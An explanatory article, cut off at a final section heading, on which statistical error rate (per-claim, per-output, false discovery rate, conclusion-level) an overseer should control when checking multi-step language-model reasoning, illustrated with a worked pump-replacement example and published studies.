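# Which Error Rate to Control When Overseeing Multi-Step AI Reasoning

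## Claims, reasoning graphs and the error rates that can be promised

Large language models answer hard questions by writing out a chain of reasoning. They take facts from documents or memory, draw inferences from them and reach a conclusion. Before relying on the conclusion, an overseer checks the reasoning by reading it, asking a second model or running a program. Every such check misses some mistakes. The overseer can limit how often a single wrong statement passes, how often a whole answer contains any wrong statement, or the share of passed statements that are wrong. Statisticians who test many hypotheses at once have faced the same choice among error rates for decades, and researchers have begun to apply their methods to language models.

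### Splitting an output into claims

The unit of counting is the claim, one statement in a piece of reasoning that can be right or wrong. The output is everything the model produced for one task, including both the reasoning and the conclusion. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) call a claim an atomic proposition and deliberately don't define where one claim ends and the next begins. They leave that to a "claim splitter", which in practice is a language model instructed to split a text into separate statements.

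Splitters mostly reproduce a response's claims faithfully. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated its response, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. But splitters differ. *TriQua* (2026) compares several on whether each claim follows from the source text and whether a reader can understand it alone. VeriScore, an existing splitter, did best on understandability but worse on faithfulness to the source, partly because it sometimes added information that the text did not contain.

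The number of claims in an output depends partly on the tool used to split it. This affects promises about the share of wrong claims more than promises that an output contains no errors. If a finer splitter cuts each of nine sound claims in two and leaves one wrong claim whole, the share of wrong claims falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 19, but the output still contains an error. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, note that it makes no sense to call an output a certain fraction factual before choosing a splitter.

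Long reasoning traces also contain a good deal of text that asserts nothing an overseer could pass as sound. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, cut traces roughly into sentences, and cut a sentence in two where its halves do different jobs. In "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", the first half is a claim and the second a plan. Plans, reflections on earlier steps and restatements each get their own label in this scheme. (An overseer who counts restatements as fresh claims will count a repeated mistake twice.)

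### Drawing the reasoning graph

A reasoning graph has claims as its nodes and an arrow from each premise to each claim the model inferred from it. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting claim.

For example, a water plant might ask a model whether to replace a pump. The plant attaches its logs and its rule, which is to replace any pump that wastes more than 100,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. The model's answer contains ten claims.

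| No. | Claim | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pump moves 20% less water per hour than when it was new | Flow log |
| 2 | It draws 100 kilowatts, as it did when new | Electricity records |
| 3 | It runs 6,000 hours a year | Operating log |
| 4 | Each cubic metre of water now takes 25% more energy | 1, 2 |
| 5 | The pump uses 600,000 kWh a year | 2, 3 |
| 6 | Lost efficiency wastes 120,000 kWh a year | 4, 5 |
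| 7 | The plant should replace the pump | 6 |
| 8 | The pump runs about 16 hours on an average day | 3 |
| 9 | It stands idle about 8 hours on an average day | 8 |
| 10 | It runs 500 hours in an average month | 3 |

A conclusion's support set consists of the conclusion and every claim it rests on, directly or indirectly. The support set of the recommendation, claim 7, is claims 1 to 7. Claims 8, 9 and 10 are by-products, so an error in the idle hours figure does not affect the case for a new pump.

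A set of claims is ancestor-closed if it contains every premise of every claim in it. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) requires this of every set its method returns. Claims 3, 8 and 9 form such a set, but claims 6 and 7 alone do not, because a reader would see the recommendation without the figures it is based on.

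In practice a language model draws the arrows too. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for drawing them. The premises of a step are a set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it, but no longer does if any one is removed. Asked for the premises of each step, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found 94% of them in grade-school problems and 90% in competition problems. It more often drew too many arrows than too few, and about 14% of its arrows were superfluous in grade-school problems and 31% in competition problems. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) uses a similar minimality rule with a newer annotator, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose instructions forbid drawing an arrow between two steps merely because they concern the same object.

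Long traces are harder to graph. Lee and colleagues found that human annotators agreed closely on the arrows, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, one author had already divided the text into segments, so the figure doesn't reflect disagreement about where to divide it. The best model they tested had an F1 score of 0.65 against the human arrows. F1 combines the share of true arrows found with the share of drawn arrows that are right. An arrow counted as right only if it also had the correct label out of 14, so the score probably understates how well the model found the arrows themselves. For one model on competition mathematics, traces averaged about 456 segments. Each segment had only 1.3 to 2.0 incoming arrows on average, which suggests that a typical step depends on very few others even in a long argument.

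A missing arrow does more harm than an extra one. If the annotator overlooks the link from claim 3 to claim 5, the running hours drop out of the recommendation's support set, and a mistake in them seems not to affect the recommendation. An extra arrow only makes the overseer check more than necessary. Rubin-Toles and colleagues accept extra arrows for this reason. They also found that GPT-4o did poorly at drawing graphs for long outputs, and that the graphs for biographies, whose facts do not build on each other, were nonsensical.

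An overseer can use the graph to judge each claim by its own step. Rubin-Toles and colleagues had annotators ask whether a claim would be true if all its ancestors in the graph were true. By this standard, a claim is wrong if it misreports its source or does not follow from its premises. If the operating log actually shows 4,000 hours, claim 3 is wrong by this standard. The multiplication in claim 5 is correct, and its result is wrong only because it inherits the error in claim 3. Mukherjee and colleagues call the first a native error and the second an accumulation error. In the definitions below, "wrong" refers only to native errors, and the support set accounts for inherited errors.

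### Certifying a claim and flagging one

Certifying a claim means passing it as sound. In statistical terms, an overseer who certifies a claim rejects the null hypothesis that the claim is not sound. A null hypothesis is a default assumption that only evidence can overturn.

The p-value is the chance of seeing evidence at least as favourable as the evidence at hand if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose an overseer has collected 199 claims that experts judged wrong and has a checker that gives higher scores to claims that look sounder. Three of the 199 wrong claims score at least as high as claim 4. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a formula that adds one to both counts, so the p-value of claim 4 is (1 + 3)/(1 + 199) = 0.02. The overseer certifies any claim whose p-value is at or below a level fixed in advance, so if that level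 is 0.05, the overseer certifies claim 4.

If claim 4 were wrong in the way the 199 are, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, so its p-value would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. In their paper on *DAGGER*, a method for testing hypotheses arranged in a graph, Ramdas, Chen and colleagues (2018) state the general requirement that, under a true null, the chance of a p-value at or below t is at most t, for every t between 0 and 1. With fewer than 19 wrong claims for comparison, the formula cannot give a p-value as low as 0.05, however good the new claim looks.

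A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that claim 4 has a 2% chance of being wrong, a reading Wasserstein and Lazar warn against in *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016). That chance also depends on how many of the claims being checked are wrong. Suppose a checker certifies 5% of wrong claims and 90% of sound ones. If 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, it certifies on average 1 wrong claim and 882 sound ones, so about 0.1% of the certified claims are wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 are wrong, it certifies on average 45 wrong claims and 90 sound ones, so a third of the certified claims are wrong.

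Flagging means raising an alarm about a claim or a whole run. This reverses the null hypothesis, so the overseer now assumes that the claim is sound unless there is evidence against it. Angelopoulos and colleagues use their formula in this direction when they compare new cases with ordinary ones to find the unusual ones. A level of 0.05 then limits false alarms to 5% of sound claims, but it doesn't limit how many wrong claims go unflagged. Even a monitor that never raises an alarm meets this limit, so an overseer who treats every unflagged claim as certified is relying on a guarantee that the method doesn't provide.

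### The error rates

Suppose an overseer certifies R claims in an output, of which V are wrong. The overseer sees R and does not see V.

- The **per-claim error rate** is the chance that the overseer certifies a given wrong claim. The level of a single test limits it.
- The **per-output error rate** is the chance that V is at least 1, so that what the overseer keeps of the output contains at least one wrong claim. Statisticians call it the familywise error rate.
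- The **conclusion-level error rate** is the chance that an accepted conclusion has a wrong claim in its support set.
- The **false discovery proportion** (FDP) is V/R in one particular case, or zero if the overseer certifies nothing.
- The **false discovery rate** (FDR) is the average of the FDP over repeated cases.
- **FDP exceedance** is the chance that the FDP is above a stated limit, such as 10%.

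The conclusion-level error rate is the share of accepted conclusions that rest on a wrong claim. Suppose an overseer handles 1,000 outputs and accepts the conclusion in 200 of them, 20 of which rest on a wrong claim. The conclusion-level error rate is then 20 in 200, or 10%. Dividing by all 1,000 outputs gives 2%, which is too low for a reader who sees only accepted conclusions. The per-claim error rate has only wrong claims in its denominator, so it doesn't measure what share of the certified claims are wrong.

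Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, introduced the FDR as a milder target than the familywise rate. The two are equal when every null hypothesis is true, which here means that every claim is wrong, because any certified claim then makes the FDP 100%. If some claims are sound, the FDR is smaller, because an output with one wrong claim among ten enters the average as an FDP of only 10%. A limit on the per-output error rate therefore also limits the FDR, but the per-output rate can be very high even when the FDR is limited. Because the FDR is an average, it can also be low when a few outputs have a very high FDP. Controlling FDP exceedance limits how often such outputs occur. Mohri and Hashimoto offer a guarantee of this kind alongside their main one, that with a set probability at least a chosen share of the retained claims is right.

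### How one 2% becomes 18.3%

Suppose each of the ten claims about the pump is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, and the overseer certifies all ten without checking them. All ten are sound in 0.98¹⁰ = 81.7% of outputs, so the per-output error rate is 18.3%. The recommendation needs only claims 1 to 7, which are all sound in 0.98⁷ = 86.8% of outputs, so its support set is flawed in the remaining 13.2%. The FDR is 2%. The per-claim error rate is 100%, because the overseer certifies every wrong claim.

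Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but often doubtful, because a model that misreads a document may well misread it several times. The table keeps the 2% error rate fixed and changes only how the errors are distributed across outputs. In the middle column, the ten claims in an output are either all wrong or all right, and in the last column, no output contains more than one wrong claim.

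| Rate when the overseer certifies all ten claims | Independent errors | All ten wrong together | Never two in one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-claim error rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Per-output error rate | 18.3% | 2% | 20% |
| Conclusion-level error rate | 13.2% | 2% | 14% |
| FDR | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| FDP exceedance, limit 10% | 1.6% | 2% | 0% |

With the same model and the same claims, an overseer who promises a rate of at most 5% keeps that promise in all three columns if the rate is the FDR, but in only one if it is the per-output error rate. The gap between the two rates grows as outputs get longer. For outputs with 100 claims and independent errors, the FDR stays at 2% while the per-output error rate rises to 86.7%.

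These rates also differ in whether the location of an error matters. If one of ten certified claims is wrong, the FDP is 10% whichever claim it is. An error in claim 9, the idle hours, leaves the recommendation standing, but an error in claim 2, the power draw, means the support set is flawed. Only the conclusion-level error rate distinguishes these two cases, and how much the difference matters depends on the consequences of each error for the plant.

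An error in claim 3 carries into claims 5 through 10, so counting inherited errors gives seven wrong claims out of ten and raises the FDP from 10% to 70%. The per-output error rate stays the same if the certified set is ancestor-closed, because any set containing an inherited error then also contains the original error. Two published FDR figures can therefore differ sevenfold on identical outputs, so readers need to know whether each one includes inherited errors.

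### Calibration and what a guarantee averages over

An overseer can't infer any of these rates from a checker's own confidence, since a checker that reports 95% confidence may be right far less often. Overseers usually set the checker's threshold using a calibration set, a collection of labelled past outputs. The basic method is split conformal prediction. As Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it, the user fits a model on one part of the data and computes a score for each of n other labelled cases. The user then sorts those scores and takes as the cut-off the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate.

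Mohri and Hashimoto adapt the recipe to outputs made of claims. For each past output, they find the safe threshold, which is the lowest confidence cut-off such that it and every higher cut-off leave only correct claims. With 99 past outputs and α = 10%, the overseer sorts the 99 safe thresholds from lowest to highest, takes the 90th as the cut-off, and removes every claim in the new output whose confidence is below it. The new output's own safe threshold is unknown, but it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cut-off, in which case every remaining claim is correct. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores lead to a high cut-off that leaves few claims in the output.

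The step "equally likely to take any of the 100 places" assumes exchangeability, which means that the new output is like the calibration outputs, so their order carries no information. This assumption could fail if the method is calibrated on pump reports and then used to check reports on chemical dosing, or if the model is updated.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that this average is taken over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. An overseer has only one calibration set, which may happen to give a higher error rate than promised. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split sets of 50 labelled outputs in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, the share of fully correct outputs varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.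 They expect this spread to shrink towards zero as the calibration set grows.

More calibration data does not help with differences between kinds of case. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) points out that a marginal guarantee can hide groups that get weaker protection. If 80% of a plant's questions are routine and the checker's guarantee holds for 95% of those, it can fail for 30% of the unusual ones and still hold for 90% overall. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage can also fall well below the promised rate among cases that a user selects based on the model's predictions. A manager who opens only the reports that recommend buying a new pump is selecting cases this way.

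## Which errors reach a decision and what they cost

In the pump example, a mistake in claim 9, the idle hours, changes nothing for the plant, but a mistake in claim 4 can reverse the recommendation. Suppose the model infers that, because the pump moves 20% less water for the same power, each cubic metre takes 20% more energy. The right figure is 25%, because 1/0.8 = 1.25. The model then calculates the wasted energy in claim 6 as 600,000 − 600,000/1.2 = 100,000 kWh. The plant's rule requires more than 100,000 kWh of waste to replace a pump, so the model wrongly advises keeping it. Only claim 4 contains a mistake in its own step, but claims 6 and 7 inherit it, so an overseer who counts inherited flaws finds three wrong claims in ten.

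To choose which error rate to control, the overseer needs to know how often mistakes resemble the one in claim 4 and how much harm those mistakes do.

### What counts as an error

A claim can be false in itself, as when the model misreads the operating log, or it can fail to follow from true premises, as claim 4 does above. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a study of reasoning behaviours in language models, labels these two kinds of error separately. But it groups wrong formulas with wrong facts, so the error in claim 4 could arguably get either label. Finer categories may not tell an overseer much. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study that asked annotators to name the type of each error in physics solutions. About three quarters of the annotators' answers fell into two categories, and the researchers dropped the question.

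Reasoning can be flawed without containing a false statement. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes steps that are wrong in themselves from reasoning that omits necessary steps or includes redundant ones. If the model jumped from claim 4 to claim 6 without stating the yearly consumption, every remaining claim would still be true. Yeadon and colleagues do not count an omitted derivation as an error unless it leads to a false statement, but an overseer who certifies only claims that follow from the stated premises would not certify claim 6. Both conventions are defensible, but they produce different error counts from the same output.

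Models also correct themselves. The model might write that the pump runs 16,000 hours a year, then write that a year has only 8,760 hours and change the figure to 6,000. The false claim is still in the text, but the final argument doesn't depend on it. Yeadon and colleagues count it as an error anyway, though their pilot annotators disagreed more about how to treat this kind of exploratory reasoning than about anything else.

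Self-correction is common and often works. Lee and colleagues found that models double-checked a step mid-reasoning about 19 times per trace. Where a model explicitly replaced an earlier statement, 64% of the original statements and 84% of the replacements were correct. Models therefore often replaced statements that were already right, and about one replacement in six was wrong, so an overseer should check a replacement as carefully as any other claim.

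False statements that a model assumes for the sake of argument should be treated separately from errors, because a checker that flags them is raising false alarms. A proof by contradiction, for example, deliberately begins with a false statement. Lee and colleagues found 161 such proofs in their traces, and more than 2,500 places where a model worked through alternative cases, most of which must be false.

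### How many errors reach the answer

Lee and colleagues used their reasoning graphs to trace whether each erroneous step fed into a final answer. They gave 30 competition mathematics problems and 198 multiple-choice science questions to three open-weight reasoning models, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, all from 2025 or earlier. On average, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no path to a final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer and 14.4% into a wrong one.

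These averages give equal weight to six combinations of model and task, although one combination contains 61 errors and another 3,398. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. Lee and colleagues report that 32.8% of the errors that reached an answer led to a correct one. That figure is the average of the six combinations' ratios, so it differs from the ratio of the averages, which is 29.4% (6.0 divided by 20.4). The pooled figure is 34.9%.

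The labels are fairly noisy. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each step was correct, and when the researchers checked 153 of the errors it had marked, about 20% were not errors. They also inspected 30 of the errors that seemed to lead nowhere. In three cases, the annotating model had missed an arrow. Most of the others belonged to approaches the reasoning model had abandoned or statements it had corrected.

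The finding that most errors lead nowhere seems robust, but the split among the rest does not. When GPT-5.1 drew the graphs for DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces instead of the Gemini models, the unconnected share barely moved, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share leading to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. That second share also differs a lot between the models that wrote the traces. On the mathematics problems, 33% of erroneous steps led to a wrong answer for gpt-oss-120B, compared with 63% for Qwen2.5-32B, an older model without training in long reasoning.

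Although four errors in five never reach an answer, an overseer cannot infer that four outputs in five are fine, and most may not be. The three reasoning models made 8,134 errors in 684 traces, or about 12 per trace, of which about 2 reach an answer. The errors probably cluster in the harder problems, though, so many traces may have none. A single trace can also contain both errors that reach the answer and errors that do not. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a mathematics undergraduate used a visual tool to explore a 97-step trace whose final answer had inherited errors from earlier steps. The model had apparently tried to fix other errors on the spot, and those spread no further.

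Yeadon and colleagues studied something closer to a finished argument. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and wrote their solutions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were right and free of errors, 83 ended in a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error. The researchers then sorted those 24 by the role the error played:

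| Role of the error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Part of an exploration, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 |
| A side claim that the answer did not need | 7 |
| A numerical or algebraic slip that left the answer unchanged | 7 |
| A substantive failure in the argument for the answer | 2 |

In one of the last two, the question asked how a mute on the bridge changes a violin's acoustics, including whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, and amplitude is a different quantity from frequency. One of the slips that left the answer unchanged was a wrong factor that entered two parts of a calculation and cancelled out.

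Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The two sides agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time, but when both named a step, they named the same one only about half the time. The lead author chose the label for 16 of the 24 solutions in the table. The labellers could also see the correct answers, which could make subtle errors easier to overlook in a solution that reached the right answer. Because they recorded only the first false step, a solution in the first row could contain a worse mistake later.

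Most erroneous steps in Lee and colleagues' study did not affect the final answer, while 83 of the 107 solutions with an error (78%) in Yeadon and colleagues' study ended in a wrong answer. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Lee and colleagues counted steps in long raw traces, including every approach the model tried and dropped. Yeadon and colleagues counted whole solutions, typically ten to twelve steps long, with much less room for scratch work. An overseer should expect most errors to be harmless when checking raw reasoning, but not when checking the finished write-up.

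Correct answers can hide more errors than these 24 solutions suggest. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models engineering problems similar to the pump question and used a program to recompute every calculation it could read in the responses. Depending on the model, between 0.6% and 23.2% of correct answers contained a result that did not follow from the numbers beside it. An expert reviewed 189 of the program's flags and confirmed 171. The true share of flawed answers is likely higher, because in a separate test the program and a language-model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in correct answers.

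### Steps that change the answer

A reasoning graph shows what the written argument rests on. Another way to find out which steps matter is to rerun the model. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. Write V(s) for the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) for the chance after adding step a. The importance of the step is its advantage:

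A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In one geometry problem, the model found a sign error in the position of a point. Its chance of reaching the correct answer rose from about 52% before that step to about 94% after it, an advantage of 0.42. A similar-looking earlier step, in which the model also wondered whether it had made a mistake, had an advantage of zero.

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it raises or lowers the chance by more than 0.1. For Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps met this standard on a held-out part of five mathematics benchmarks and 2.3% on a sixth, and the share was lower when the model used its extended thinking mode. The models were small (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) and were tested only on mathematics, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current frontier models.

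Errors in the other 98% of steps could still do harm. For example, a competent model restarted just before claim 3, the 6,000 running hours, would read the same number in the log almost every time, so the step has an advantage of about zero. But if the model had written 4,000 hours, the pump would use 400,000 kWh a year and waste only 80,000, and the recommendation would flip. Applied to that faulty output, the method would probably show a large jump at claim 3. Du and colleagues give a similar example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Working out one part of it has zero advantage, even though it is necessary for the answer.

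Advantage is therefore useful for identifying, after the fact, which step changed the outcome of a particular run, but it doesn't identify the claims that a conclusion needs. Lee and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tested a related measure, which is how much a model's predictions for later steps change when a step is hidden from it. This measure recovered the arrows in their graphs little better than picking the nearest earlier steps. The support set is more useful to an overseer who must decide whether to rely on a written argument.

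The method also takes a lot of compute, since a response of 100 steps needs 5,000 completions, and no less demanding method can replace it yet. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps by reading the text. The best model got about a ninth of the highest score that the noise in the data allows. Models that the researchers trained for the task did much better on responses with wrong answers, but still did poorly on responses with right answers.

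### Writing the harm as a loss

Once overseers know which errors hurt them, they can assign a number to the harm in each possible outcome, which statisticians call a loss. An error rate is the average loss over repeated cases, so different losses give different rates. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, say that a method controls an error rate at level α if its average loss is at most α, whichever claims are wrong. They require the loss to be zero whenever the overseer certifies nothing or no claim is wrong. The idea is much older. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) derives the common rates in the same way, by changing which quantity the user averages.

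As before, R is the number of certified claims in an output and V is the number of those that are wrong.

| Harm | Loss for one output | Average loss | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong claim kept | 1 if V ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | Per-output error rate | A proof that others will build on |
| Flaw beneath the conclusion | 1 if an accepted conclusion has a wrong claim in its support set, otherwise 0 | Conclusion-level error rate, when averaged over accepted conclusions | An irreversible action |
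| Share wrong | V/R, or 0 if R = 0 | FDR | A list of facts used one at a time |
| Number wrong | V | Expected number of wrong claims | Errors that each cost the same to fix |
| Severity-weighted sum | Sum of the weights of the wrong certified claims | Expected weighted cost | Errors with very different costs |
| Share above a limit γ | 1 if V/R > γ, otherwise 0 | FDP exceedance | A batch that the buyer rejects above the limit |

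If **any wrong claim** causes the full loss, the loss is 1 when at least one claim is wrong (V ≥ 1) and 0 otherwise, so its average is P(V ≥ 1), the per-output error rate. This loss suits a proof that other people will reuse, because they may rely on any line of it, including lines that the original conclusion never needed. The overseer can make the loss stricter by also counting a claim as an error if its premises are missing, as Rubin-Toles and colleagues do in their notion of coherent factuality. The overseer can also relax it by setting the loss to 1 only when at least k claims are wrong, which makes sense if the user can tolerate a few mistakes.

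**Errors in supporting claims.** Before replacing a pump or deleting a database, the overseer needs to check the claims that support that action and can ignore the others. If the loss counts only errors in those supporting claims, its average still depends on which outputs are included. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the average is 2% over all outputs and 10% over accepted conclusions. A manager can use the 2% figure to budget for a year of bad recommendations, but an operator about to act on a single recommendation needs the 10% figure.

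The 10% is harder to guarantee. If every conclusion the model produces is flawed, then every conclusion the overseer accepts is flawed, and the rate is 100% no matter how rarely the overseer accepts one. So limiting how often the checker passes flawed conclusions is not enough, and the overseer also needs some evidence about how often the model's conclusions are sound. Xu and colleagues exclude the corresponding version of the FDR, which averages only over cases with at least one certified claim, because it is not the average of a loss as they define one.

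Suppose the plant keeps a list of certified facts about each pump, and a technician looks up a random fact from one list. The chance that this fact is wrong is V/R, the share of the list that is wrong. If technicians consult each pump's list equally often, the right figure is the average of V/R over pumps, which is the FDR. If they consult each fact equally often, long lists count for more, and the right figure is the average of V divided by the average of R, which *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* calls the marginal FDR. The two rates can differ greatly. If half the lists have two facts, one of them wrong, and the other half have 98 facts, all correct, then the FDR is 25% and the marginal FDR is 1%.

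If each wrong fact takes one service visit to correct, the loss is V, the number of wrong claims certified. Because averages add, the average of V is the sum, over all claims, of the chance that the claim is both wrong and certified, whether or not the errors are independent. For an overseer who certifies all ten pump claims, each wrong 2% of the time, the average is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 wrong claims per output. Unlike the per-output error rate, this average is the same in all three patterns of error in the earlier table.

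Dividing V by the number of wrong claims in the output, rather than by R, gives the share of wrong claims that passed. Xu and colleagues call the average of this share the average error rate. If every wrong claim has the same chance of passing, the average error rate equals the per-claim error rate whenever the output contains at least one wrong claim. This is a good loss for comparing two checkers, because a checker doesn't score better just for checking a model that makes few mistakes.

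When errors have different costs, the overseer can use a **severity-weighted sum**, giving claim i a weight wᵢ and adding up the weights of the wrong claims that passed. Suppose a mistaken decision about the pump costs $50,000, a wrong by-product figure costs $100, and any flaw in claims 1 to 7 leads to the mistaken decision. If each claim is wrong 2% of the time and nothing is checked, the expected cost is 7 × 0.02 × $50,000 + 3 × 0.02 × $100 = $7,006 per output.

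This overstates the harm, because the plant can make the mistaken decision only once, however many of the seven claims are wrong. Charging the $50,000 once per flawed support set gives about $6,600 if the errors are independent. If all ten claims are always wrong together, it gives $1,006, while the weighted sum still gives $7,006. Weights work well for errors whose costs add up, such as wrong prices on separate invoices, but the support-set loss is better for claims that support a single decision.

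Severity can also depend on what the overseer does with the evidence. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* covers the case where stronger evidence triggers a more expensive action. Suppose the plant sends an inspector if the p-value for the recommendation is at most 0.05, and replaces the pump outright if it is at most 0.01. If the recommendation is unsound, the inspection wastes $500 and the replacement wastes $50,000. The expected cost of an unsound recommendation is then at most $500 × (0.05 − 0.01) + $50,000 × 0.01 = $520. Replacement accounts for $500 of that, so the plant saves far more by lowering the 0.01 threshold than the 0.05 threshold.

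Some users accept errors only up to a certain share. A company that buys machine-labelled data might accept any batch with up to 10% wrong labels and send back the rest. For the seller, a batch with 11% wrong labels is then as bad as one with 60%, because both are returned. FDP exceedance measures how often a batch goes over the limit.

All of these losses are zero if the overseer certifies nothing, so none of them measures the harm of withholding sound claims. Statisticians measure that separately. *Recent developments towards optimality in multiple hypothesis testing* lists the false non-discovery rate, which here is the expected share of uncertified claims that are sound. *Power-enhanced multiple decision functions controlling family-wise error and false discovery rates* (2009) defines a loss for missed discoveries alongside its losses for false ones. In practice, overseers can set a limit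 on one of the rates in the table and certify as many claims as that limit allows.

The alternative is to assign a cost to each mistake. If certifying a wrong claim costs c₁, withholding a sound one costs c₀, and the claim has probability q of being wrong, then certifying has the lower expected cost when q × c₁ < (1 − q) × c₀, which simplifies to q < c₀/(c₀ + c₁). With c₁ = $50,000 and c₀ = $1,000, the overseer should certify a claim only if its probability of being wrong is below 1/51, or about 2%. This rule requires q, which a p-value does not provide, and assumes that the costs of separate claims add up.

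An overseer who uses 5% out of habit has still made a judgement about how much harm each error does. *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* argues that any firm conclusion implies a belief that being mistaken would do less harm than staying undecided or concluding something else. Ordinarily, the overseer should settle on the loss from each error before looking at the test results, to avoid picking whichever error rate makes the results look best. Xu and colleagues describe procedures that stay valid even if the user chooses the claims, or in some cases the error rate, after seeing the results.

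### A right answer from a bad argument

The harm an error does is hardest to estimate when the argument still reaches a true conclusion. Suppose claims 1 to 5 are correct, but in claim 6 the model calculates the wasted energy as 25% of 600,000 kWh, or 150,000 kWh. The correct figure is 120,000 kWh, because the 25% applies to what the pump would have used when it was new. Both figures are above 100,000 kWh, so the recommendation to replace the pump is still right.

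If the plant only needs to decide whether to replace this pump, the mistake does no harm. But suppose an engineer saves the calculation and applies it to a second pump, which also uses 600,000 kWh a year and needs 18% more energy per cubic metre than when it was new. The saved method puts the waste at 108,000 kWh a year, so the plant would buy a new pump. The correct figure is about 91,500 kWh, which means the plant should keep the old one.

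The loss therefore has to depend on how people will use the output. If they will use only the answer, the loss is 1 when an accepted conclusion is false. If they will also use the argument, the loss should be 1 when anything in the support set is wrong. If the graph has no missing arrows, the first loss can never exceed the second, because a conclusion cannot be false when its sources are right and every step leading to it is sound. A limit on the conclusion-level error rate therefore also protects people who need only the answer. However, the overseer will reject some right answers because of flaws that did not affect them.

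The 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues studied give a rough idea of the size of this gap. An overseer who accepted them all would accept 107 (45%) with at least one error, 92 (39%) with a flaw in the support set, leaving out errors that the models repaired and those in side claims, and 83 (35%) with a wrong answer. The 39% figure could well be too low, since the researchers recorded only the first error in each solution.

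Four percentage points matter more if someone first removes the wrong answers. Developers often do this when they collect model-written solutions as training data, because answers are easy to compare. Here, 154 solutions would remain, all with correct answers. Of these, 24 (16%) would contain an error, and in 9 (6%) the error would be part of the argument for the answer. Ling and colleagues name this as a risk when developers train models on other models' reasoning or use it to annotate datasets. After this filtering, the share of wrong answers is zero, so an overseer cannot use it to measure the harm.

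Automatic checkers are weak at catching errors in solutions that reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. Providing the answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions that the checkers flagged by 30 percentage points. For the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the checkers flagged about half without the answer, and providing it changed that share by −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3). Ling and colleagues also found that the correct answer was little help in judging individual steps. Across four models and three types of error, it made a statistically significant difference in only one of twelve comparisons, and that difference was tiny.

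A further experiment by Yeadon and colleagues suggests why. They gave seven of the checkers solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were correct. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the checkers were given the true answer, although the reasoning was identical. The checkers seem to have relied heavily on whether a solution's final answer matched the one they were given. Flaws in the rule itself are even harder to catch. When Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules behind correct results, their numerical checks flagged none, and each of four language-model judges called at most about a third of them errors.

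If the calibration labels record only whether the final answer was right, a threshold set on them can limit how often accepted answers are wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that the arguments are sound. An overseer who expects people to reuse the reasoning needs calibration labels for the claims in the support set. The calibration set should include enough right answers with flawed arguments to show whether the checker can find them, and the checker should not see the reference answer while it works.

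## Controlling the error rate of each claim

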